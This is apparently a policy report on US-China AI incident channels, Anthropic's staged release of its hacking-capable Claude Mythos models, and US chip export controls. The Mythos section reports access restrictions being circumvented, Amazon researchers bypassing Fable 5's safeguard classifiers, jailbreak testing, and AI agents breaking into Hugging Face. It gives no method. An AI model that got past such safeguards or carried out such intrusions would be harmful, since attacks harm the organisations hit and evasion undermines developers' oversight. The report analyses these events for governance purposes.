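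With this message, the sender would give Chinese defenders something to act on at once and admit what it does not know. But a government that had ordered the attack could send the same message. Ports are an obvious military target, and the evidence that could show whether the US government had ordered the attack, such as the model's instructions and logs, would be in the United States. Chinese officials might also fear that any reply would reveal to the attacker which intrusions had succeeded. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria and an agreed response, one side could misread a technical event as an attack.

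How far the message should reassure Beijing depends on how likely Washington would be to send it in each case:

odds of an accident after the message = odds before × (chance of the message if it was an accident ÷ chance of the message if it was an attack)

A message from Washington that merely denies an attack achieves little, because Washington might also send one as cover for a real attack. As an illustration with invented percentages, suppose Chinese officials start by thinking an accident and an attack equally likely. They believe Washington would send the message after 90% of accidents and 60% of deliberate attacks. Receiving it raises the odds of an accident from 1 to 1 to only 1.5 to 1 (0.9 ÷ 0.6), a 60% chance. If the message includes evidence that an attacker would rarely hand over, officials might expect it after only 10% of attacks. If they still expect it after 90% of accidents,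 the odds rise to 9 to 1, a 90% chance of an accident.

Chinese officials could also misread silence. Under the first set of figures, Washington would send no message after 10% of accidents and 40% of attacks, so officials who heard nothing would put the chance of an accident at only 20%. But Washington may be silent because the developer has not noticed that its model was involved. OpenAI took about eight days to connect its models to the break-in at Hugging Face.

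An agreement made beforehand could reduce these dangers. It could list the facts a first message must contain and set a time for the next update. It could also specify the evidence to follow, such as the times of the model's actions and digital fingerprints of the files it left behind, which the victim could compare with its own records. The sender would promise to preserve the full logs and perhaps to let experts from a country both sides trust examine them. Both governments could agree that an alert is not an admission of legal responsibility and that early silence proves nothing. Regular test messages and a yearly exercise would show whether anyone answers.

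Some of this evidence would be hard to share because logs can expose trade secrets and a list of damaged systems can reveal weak points in a country's defences. According to EconoTimes, Brookings fellow Kyle Chan suggests starting with limited, non-sensitive technical information.

The agreement would also need to specify whose models a government must report. Bessent spoke of each nation's own models, but many Chinese models are open-weight. If someone in a third country used one to attack an American hospital, the model's Chinese developer might have no way of knowing about the attack or stopping it.

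### Whether the channel is more than a symbol

Supporters of early talks point out that officials can agree on forms and telephone numbers more easily before a crisis than during one. The Soviet Union and the United States set up a hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis, and the nuclear accident convention came only after Chernobyl. Researchers at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, argue in the full title of their article that the two governments "need a habit of talking" (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). ABC News reports that Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, sees the September summit's emphasis on working-level contacts as an effort to make stability more durable. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, has said that cooperation may not resolve every challenge but that "none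 can be resolved without it" (The Yeshiva World, 2026, *NO ILLUSIONS*).

Sceptics can point to what the governments have done since May. The September agreements on AI did not include the protocol that Bessent promised in Beijing. Trump says he does not mind guardrails unless they would leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. Bessent said after Shenzhen that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead. Each side also attributes the other's interest in talks to weakness. Bessent said in May that China wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead, while Chinese commentators said that Washington had asked for talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026).

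The channel could be useful even during an AI race. The United States and the Soviet Union were building nuclear weapons as fast as they could in 1963, and the hotline was useful because neither trusted the other. It didn't slow the arms race, and an AI channel would not slow the AI race. The more serious objection is that the two governments have announced a channel without settling any of the details that made the older ones work. Until they name duty offices and exchange a test message, the sceptics have the stronger case. Trump and Xi will have an early opportunity to do both when they meet again in Miami, which is due to happen in mid-December.

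Even through a well-run channel, each government can share only what it knows. Without a federal reporting law, Washington could promise Beijing a prompt warning and then learn of the incident from the news. A two-way channel would also leave other countries without a warning. The accident convention requires governments to notify every country that a release may affect, whereas an AI channel between Washington and Beijing would not have warned Australia in June.

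## Claude Mythos, a model kept from general release

A developer that finds a dangerous ability in its own model can warn people before anything goes wrong by withholding the model from general release and letting defenders use it first. Anthropic did this on 7 April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that had proved unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In this method, called staged access, a developer starts with a few trusted users and adds more as its safeguards improve.

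### The first partners

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the programme, names eleven outside partners, all American, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to groups working on open-source security. It expected other developers, some less careful, to build models with the same abilities before long, and wanted its partners to find and fix software flaws before then.

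Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing on 2 June and explained its choices a little further. Each had to meet security requirements and have software on which a successful attack could be catastrophic. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing organisations by the number of people an attack could affect makes sense for protecting as many people as possible with few places, but it favours companies that supply the whole world. The power grid of a country of ten million people would fall far short of that figure, although its failure would be a disaster there.

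SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that a small group from a private online forum got around the restriction on the day Mythos Preview was announced and kept using the model, though not for hacking. Fortune (2026) reported that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no sign that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's systems. As far as has been reported, the group did not obtain the model's weights, so Anthropic could still cut off its access. But every partner or contractor with access gives outsiders another way to reach the model.

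### Evidence of the danger

Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times. On CyberGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, the model scored 83.1%, against 66.6% for Anthropic's next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, according to DataNorth's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity*.

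Tests by Britain's AI Security Institute carry more weight than a company's own claims, because a company has an interest in making its product sound powerful. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, a model has to break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of the expert-level tasks, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. The second was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

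The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to their network, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Mythos Preview also failed a second simulation, of an industrial control system.

*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that the institute tested a newer version in May, which finished the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement precisely. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from about 11% to 60% for 3 successes in 10 and from about 31% to 83% for 6 in 10. Success in a simulation that no model had completed before is better evidence of progress.

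In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called the announcement a "fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He also objected that Anthropic asked the public to trust it without releasing details. The British results show that Mythos Preview was clearly ahead of Opus 4.6 at carrying out a long attack, but they do not settle whether it was better at finding flaws. Anthropic acknowledged in May that models already on general sale could find large numbers of flaws.

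### Which governments got access, and when

Anthropic was already discussing Mythos Preview's hacking abilities with US officials when it announced the model. It had privately warned senior officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks in 2026 much more likely, according to an Axios report cited by ThePrint. Britain's institute was testing the model soon after the announcement.

The US government wanted more access to Mythos for itself and less for others. Anthropic had earlier refused to give the US military unconditional use of its models, and the government had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. On 17 April, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went to the White House, which was seeking wider access to Mythos (Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026)). Axios' *Scoop: White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* (2026)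 reported that by the end of the month officials were drafting guidance to let agencies use the model despite the label.

At the same time, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, which would have brought the total to around 120. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that the administration cited security and a shortage of computing capacity. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Five weeks later Anthropic added twice as many organisations as it had first planned, after what it called close collaboration with the government. The White House had apparently objected more to having too little say over the users than to their number.

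Other governments had to ask for access. Japan's three largest banks asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent for it when he visited Tokyo in May, and the Japanese government pressed Washington on their behalf (Jiji Press's *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026)). Several American banks already had the model by then, according to The Star's *Japan megabanks to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos in about two weeks* (2026). On 2 June, Japan's finance minister said that the government and several financial institutions were among those newly given access (Jiji Press's *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access* (2026)).

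India's finance minister discussed the danger with bank leaders on 23 April. The government then asked the US government and Anthropic for equitable access, according to The Free Press Journal's *India In Talks With US, Anthropic To Get Mythos' Early Access*. While India waited, its cybersecurity agency used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model on general sale, to check the national identity system and government login systems, Outlook Business reported. By early June, India had reportedly secured access for critical sectors (MyInd's *India secures early access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI for critical sectors*).

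The European Union waited the longest of these. Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. OpenAI meanwhile offered the Commission access to one of its new models, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A Commission spokesperson said the AI Office would gain enforcement powers in August and could then ensure access if needed.

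At the start of June, Anthropic agreed to let ENISA join Glasswing (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release*, 2026). Then the US government intervened, and on 1 July the Commission confirmed that the offer had not yet led to "effective access" (MLex, *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access*, 2026). By 10 September, ENISA had access to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview (Euronews, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later*, 2026). Anthropic had released the newer Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners nine days earlier, but ENISA did not have access to that version (Nieuws.nl, *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI*, 2026).

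In its June announcement, Anthropic did not name the 15 or more countries whose organisations it had admitted. Latent Space's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, a news digest, mentions NATO and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. China was never likely to be included, because Anthropic presented the model as a reason for the United States and its allies to keep a "decisive lead" in AI. Most countries had no organisation in the programme.

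### General release, with hacking requests blocked

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with extra safeguards. Separate AI systems called classifiers detect requests about hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation and pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has the hacking safeguards lifted, only to Glasswing partners.

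The release therefore depended on whether the safeguards would hold. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single trick that unlocks a class of harmful behaviour, and found none, but Britain's institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

Three days after the release, the US government barred foreign nationals from both models after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended the models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass exposed nothing unique to Mythos, because several weaker models found the same flaws that, according to Amazon's report, Fable 5 had found. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

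Defenders outside the programme gained less from Fable 5 than the public did, because the classifiers also block much legitimate security work. Since 6 October, six months after the first partners started, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access, which include Mythos 5.1 and looser safeguards.

### How much time defenders gained

The adaptation time depends on which release counts as making the capability widely available. Counting from the announcement on 7 April, with 30.4 days to a month:

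| Event | Date | Months after 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| First public release, with safeguards | 9 June 2026 | 63 ÷ 30.4 = 2.1 |
| Public release restored | 1 July 2026 | 85 ÷ 30.4 = 2.8 |
| ENISA reported to have Mythos 5 | 10 September 2026 | 156 ÷ 30.4 = 5.1 |
| Many other companies have comparable models (Anthropic's forecast) | December 2026 to June 2027 | about 8 to 14 |

Some partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement, so their head start was slightly longer. If Fable 5's safeguards work, the last row matters most, because attackers gain the full ability only when someone releases a comparable model without safeguards or steals one.

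Rivals may have been faster than Anthropic forecast. By mid-May, Britain's institute had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were both well above its trend for hacking ability, which it had recently estimated to double every 4.7 months (The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*). The newer Mythos version still scored higher than GPT-5.5. In July, about three months after the Glasswing announcement, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company with real defences. It is uncertain when open-weight models will catch up. Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws as Fable 5 in the disputed Amazon report. Its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has published the weights of earlier Kimi models. But other weaker models could also find those flaws, so the result does not show that Kimi K2.7 had caught up with Mythos.

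Defenders used the time mainly to find flaws. In the first month or so, about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. The security company Palo Alto Networks issued a release with more than five times its usual number of patches.

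Open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain, did worse. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects, and reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the findings that the model had rated high or critical in severity. They confirmed that 90.6% were real flaws and 62.4% were high or critical. But by 22 May, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down.

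The backlog then grew. Anthropic's public dashboard counts flaws of every severity. Openwall (2026), a security site, copied the dashboard's May figures, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated them.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to open-source projects | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over those 23 weeks, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week and learned of about 23 patches a week. The true number is probably higher, because some maintainers fix a flaw without announcing it. Even so, thousands of flaws that one AI model could find in the spring were apparently still unpatched in the autumn, when others could look for them too.

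Two or three months was also short by the industry's standards. Researchers who find a flaw normally wait 90 days before publishing it, so that the maker has time to fix it and users have time to update. Fable 5 came out 63 days after the Glasswing announcement.

### Delangue's objection

On 23 September, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told a high-level meeting of the UN Security Council that the biggest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI". According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he meant the unequal power of attackers and defenders, and the lead that a few companies and countries have over the rest. He wanted companies to stop keeping ever more capable systems entirely to themselves, and called for wider use of open-source AI.

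Delangue's company makes its money from hosting open models, but its staff had also needed one in July, when commercial models refused to help them analyse the attack. The history of Mythos supports his point about countries. India had to test its identity system with a weaker model, and ENISA waited five months. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and developers would probably need the most advanced tools. By then it had admitted about 200, at most 0.1 per cent of that number.

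But his remedy has a serious drawback. If Anthropic had published the weights in April, Indian and European defenders would have had the model at once, along with every criminal group with enough computing power. Defenders have to repair every flaw and persuade users to install the updates, because an attacker needs only one that is unpatched. Maintainers could not keep up with one company's reports, so thousands more people looking for flaws would probably have added to the backlog faster than they reduced it. Wider access would have helped most where an organisation can repair its own code. Businesses using Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

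The case for delaying the release therefore seems sound, but the case for letting one company and the White House choose the recipients is much weaker. The danger of Mythos did not require giving American banks access before Japanese ones, or making the EU's cybersecurity agency wait until September. A developer could give many countries' cybersecurity agencies access at the same time as its first business partners, if the agencies met the same security requirements. Each extra user would raise the risk of a leak, as the intrusion on the first day showed, but an agency can check the software its own country depends on, which a supplier in California has little reason to do.

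Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body with members from governments and companies might eventually take over such work. At the Security Council, Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed secure channels for governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts to share newly found flaws. These channels could help countries that never get the model, because knowing about a flaw in hospital software is more important to a government than having the AI that found it.

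## American export controls on chips and model weights

Keeping Mythos from general release could gain Anthropic time only until another developer built a comparable model without safeguards. The United States tries to delay this in China by restricting exports of the chips a developer there would need. In January 2025 it also issued a rule on the export of some closed models' weights, but never enforced it.

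### Why governments control chips

Training data and research ideas cross borders as files or in people's heads, but chips are physical goods, and very few companies can make the best ones.

American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the chips that train frontier models. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of them, using machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML in the Netherlands sells these machines. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the processor. Other firms, many of them Taiwanese, then build the chips into servers, often eight to a server. Almost every step uses American software or machinery, so the United States claims authority even over chips that never enter the country.

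A developer also needs a great many chips at once. Nvidia's H200 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but in training perhaps 40% of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴, does useful work. Ninety days last about 7.8 million seconds, so a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,000 chips

At an assumed price of $30,000 each, the chips would cost about $1 billion. They would fill some 4,000 servers, which together would weigh about 500 tonnes and draw 40 megawatts, excluding cooling. A data centre of that size is hard to hide, but smugglers can move the hardware one crate at a time.

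Running a model takes far less hardware than training it. A single server with eight H200s could hold the 400-billion-parameter model from the first section, so chip controls do little to stop someone who already has its weights from running it.

### The rules from 2022 to 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls. On 7 October 2022 it restricted exports to China of advanced chips, computers that contain them, and chipmaking equipment (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). The limits applied to chips that combined high processing power with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections that kept them within the limits.

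The 2023 rule closed that gap by dropping the test of connection speed. It relies mainly on total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip for China, the H20. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added controls on high-bandwidth memory and on more chipmaking equipment, which made it harder for China to build its own substitutes.

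### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended chip licensing to the whole world. Eighteen close partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could have bought chips almost freely, while China and other countries under US arms embargoes could have bought none. Most other countries would have had a quota of roughly 50,000 advanced chips each until 2027, with more for data centres that met American security standards. Since 50,000 chips could complete the 10²⁶ FLOP run in about 58 days, the quotas would have limited how many large models a country could train but would not have prevented it from training one.

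The rule also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It exempted open-weight models because American export law does not cover published information. A licensing rule can make a company liable for sending weights abroad and require it to guard the copies it keeps in foreign data centres, though it cannot physically stop anyone from copying a file.

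Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. Two days before that deadline, BIS announced it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally repealed it only in November 2026, removing the export classification for model weights, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

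American export rules therefore no longer single out model weights. The US government can still intervene in individual cases, as it did in June 2026 when it barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models. But companies can't plan for such orders, and foreign customers can't predict what might trigger them.

### Permission to sell to China

The Trump administration at first tightened the chip controls by requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025. It relented in July, and in December the president said that Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200.

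The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. Until then, officials had presumed they would refuse such licences. They now judge each application on its merits if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The seller must show that American customers will not have to wait longer for chips, and may ship to China no more than half as many chips as it has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list any remote users from China and several other countries.

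The chips must be tested in the United States, so they pass through the country on their way from Taiwan. This also allowed the government to collect a 25% tariff on the sales, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

### The November 2026 rule

Chinese companies could also use American chips without importing them, by renting computing power in other countries. The House of Representatives has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Even without that bill, BIS announced a rule on 16 November that regulates the chips in a data centre according to who will use them.

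The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires sellers to obtain a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies a "significant volume" of computing power to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. The law firm Morrison Foerster put the threshold at a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social networks use. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, when the rule took effect, to obtain a licence.

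The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. And it makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have advanced chips made abroad. Such orders are a known weakness in the controls. In 2024 TSMC stopped supplying a Chinese customer after a TSMC-made chip turned up in a processor from Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips.

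The rules in early December 2026 are as follows.

| Transaction | Status |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's newest chips to China | Officials presume refusal, which amounts to a ban |
| H200-class chips from the United States to China | Licence possible, case by case |
| Advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company in another country | Officials presume refusal |
| Chips to a foreign data centre that serves Chinese companies above the threshold | Licence possible, case by case |
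| Chips to the five added countries | Licence needed, unless the buyer's ultimate parent is American and the seller files reports |
| Chips to close allies such as Britain or Japan | Generally no licence, if the seller knows of no restricted user |
| Renting computing power to a Chinese company below the threshold | Generally no licence |
| Model weights, open or closed | No specific control |

In May 2026, BIS reminded exporters that chip sales to Chinese-owned companies abroad had needed a licence since November 2023 (Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*). Under the 2023 rule, a Chinese company that wants to buy chips for its own data centre in Malaysia can expect a refusal, but a Malaysian company that wants to buy the same chips and rent them to that Chinese company may get a licence.

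### How many chips China can get

Chinese developers can get American chips by smuggling them, buying them legally or renting them. In 2025, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published one of the most careful estimates of smuggling. It put the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because researchers have to infer the total from court cases, online advertisements and trade data.

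Legal sales could be much larger. On 19 November the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reported that Nvidia and AMD, its main American rival, had asked to sell China 3.4 million chips and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the approvals included 75,000 Nvidia chips each for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. The records date from May and list the chips as "Approved, not shipped".

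In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached China (Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The Chinese government was also holding them back. It let in the first deliveries for ByteDance and Tencent only in August, under import licences granted case by case, and most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

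Nvidia's sales of licensed products to China then rose quickly, reaching $2.4 billion in its third quarter, but on 17 November the company announced that it was no longer shipping them (Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026)). It gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

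The table compares these figures with the 32,000 chips in the example. It treats every chip as an H200 and again assumes a price of $30,000.

| Source | Chips | 90-day runs of 10²⁶ FLOP they could support at once |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggling in 2024, low estimate | 10,000 | 0.3 |
| Smuggling in 2024, median estimate | 140,000 | 4.4 |
| Nvidia's licensed sales in one quarter | about 80,000 | 2.5 |
| All approvals to May 2026, if shipped | 879,000 | 27 |
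| Rental in one data centre without a licence | about 760 | 0.02 |

The last row divides the threshold of 12 million by the H200's TPP of 15,800, which gives about 760 chips. With that many, the example run would take more than ten years. A Chinese company might try to rent 760 chips in each of 43 data centres, but training on them together would require a network linking the sites, and BIS counts linked data centres as one.

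Smuggled chips are also less useful than the table suggests, because they are spread across many buyers and a developer needs thousands in one place. Still, the median estimate of chips smuggled in a single year is more than four times what the example run requires. The 879,000 approvals are six times that estimate, so American licensing decisions may affect China's supply more than smuggling does.

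### Smuggling cases and enforcement

In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, including H200s. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, or one sixth of the number in the example. On the same day, President Trump announced that Nvidia could legally sell H200s to China. Earlier that year, prosecutors in Singapore had charged three men with fraud over servers worth about $390 million, which had gone to Malaysia and possibly further.

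The largest known investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented computing power in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese customers. US authorities suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reports that Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia came to $12 billion.

The Megaspeed case has moved slowly. According to a US government statement quoted by ABC News, the Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 but did not ask Nvidia for sales records until May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. American agents and Singapore police inspected Megaspeed that same month. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary,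 Howard Lutnick, might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing.

BIS also has few people to check where chips go. In 2025, CNAS found that a single export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. If the servers for the example run were spread ten to a site, and that officer inspected one site every working day, visiting them all would take 400 working days. A smuggler could move them again in that time.

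The bureau has to promote sales as well as police them. Three people told The Information that Kessler had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Agencies rarely announce that other departments wrote their rules, and this announcement suggests that the White House did not trust the Commerce Department to close the gap alone.

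### Chips that report their location

A function that verified a chip's location would make many inspection visits unnecessary. The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have such a function before export. ABC News reported in November 2026 that senators were still seeking legislation to track chips.

The usual proposal relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns it, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so

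maximum distance = round-trip time in milliseconds × 200 km ÷ 2

Suppose a buyer says a chip is in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. If the chip answers a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, it must be within 200 kilometres of that server. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds to reply. Its owner could delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but could not speed up the signal to make it seem closer.

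A slow reply is harder to interpret. It may mean that someone has moved the chip, but it may also mean that the network is busy or the signal took an indirect route. Repeating the test from several servers would reduce false alarms.

A location check fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key, because a small device in Johor could then respond in place of a chip in Shenzhen. An owner could also disconnect the chip, since it doesn't need the internet to train a model. Regulators would know that it had stopped responding, but not where it was. Chips could be designed to shut down without regular approval, but Nvidia opposes remote shutdown because hackers or a hostile government could exploit it. A location check also doesn't stop a customer in Shenzhen from renting a chip in Malaysia and using it remotely, because the chip never leaves Malaysia.

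Nvidia announced optional location software for data centre operators in December 2025. A smuggler would not install it, but an honest company could use it to notice missing servers. Chinese buyers may be the hardest to persuade to install it. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain suspected tracking and shutdown functions in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that the chip had them.

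Location checks would probably help most against the kind of diversion that investigators suspect in the Megaspeed case, where a large buyer has a known address and continuing business with Nvidia. Thousands of chips that fell silent in the same week would tell an understaffed agency where to send its officer. (The same records could help an international inspectorate count chips.)

### Whether the controls slowed China

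Nobody can observe what Chinese developers would have built without the controls, so the evidence of their effect is indirect. The founder of DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for his company than money. Licence applications also suggest a shortage. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Nvidia and AMD then applied to sell China 17 times as many in about six months, although they may have asked for more than they expected to sell.

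Critics of the controls often cite DeepSeek's V3 model, which performed about as well as some of the best American models of the time. DeepSeek trained it in 2024 on only 2,048 H800s, using about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, one thirtieth of the amount in the example. Scarcity may have encouraged DeepSeek to use its chips more efficiently. But Nvidia had designed the H800 to stay within the 2022 limits, so V3's success is partly evidence that the rule was badly drawn. Developers with plenty of chips can also use efficient methods to train larger models.

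The other objection is that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced chips had fallen from 95% to zero. He argued in April 2026 that giving up the market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News. James reports that by August, when H200s began to arrive, Chinese-made chips were taking over the Chinese market.

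The controls probably sped up Chinese chipmaking by giving Chinese AI companies a reason to buy local chips that they would otherwise have avoided. But Beijing set up its main state investment fund for chips in 2014, eight years before the first of these rules. Its restrictions on H200 imports show that it would now protect its chipmakers even if Washington lifted every control. Chinese factories still lack ASML's best machines and enough high-bandwidth memory. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine that had not yet produced a working chip.

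The controls seem to have limited how many large models Chinese companies can train and run at once, without preventing them from building good ones. The controls on chipmaking equipment look more durable than those on chips, because ASML's machines, unlike chips, can't be smuggled in luggage or rented over the internet. The overall effect fits the view of Sastry and colleagues that compute controls mainly delay the spread of a capability. The delay improves safety only if defenders use it, and its length is hard to predict when policy alternates between banning and allowing sales.

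### The San Francisco Declaration and the excluded countries

The United States can't maintain these controls alone, since key suppliers are in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. In mid-November 2026, it and a group of partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, agreeing to treat protecting AI supply chains as a shared task. Ten governments signed, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결* (박, 2026), a Korean report based on the Financial Times, names nine: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. A US official expected Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden to sign the following week.

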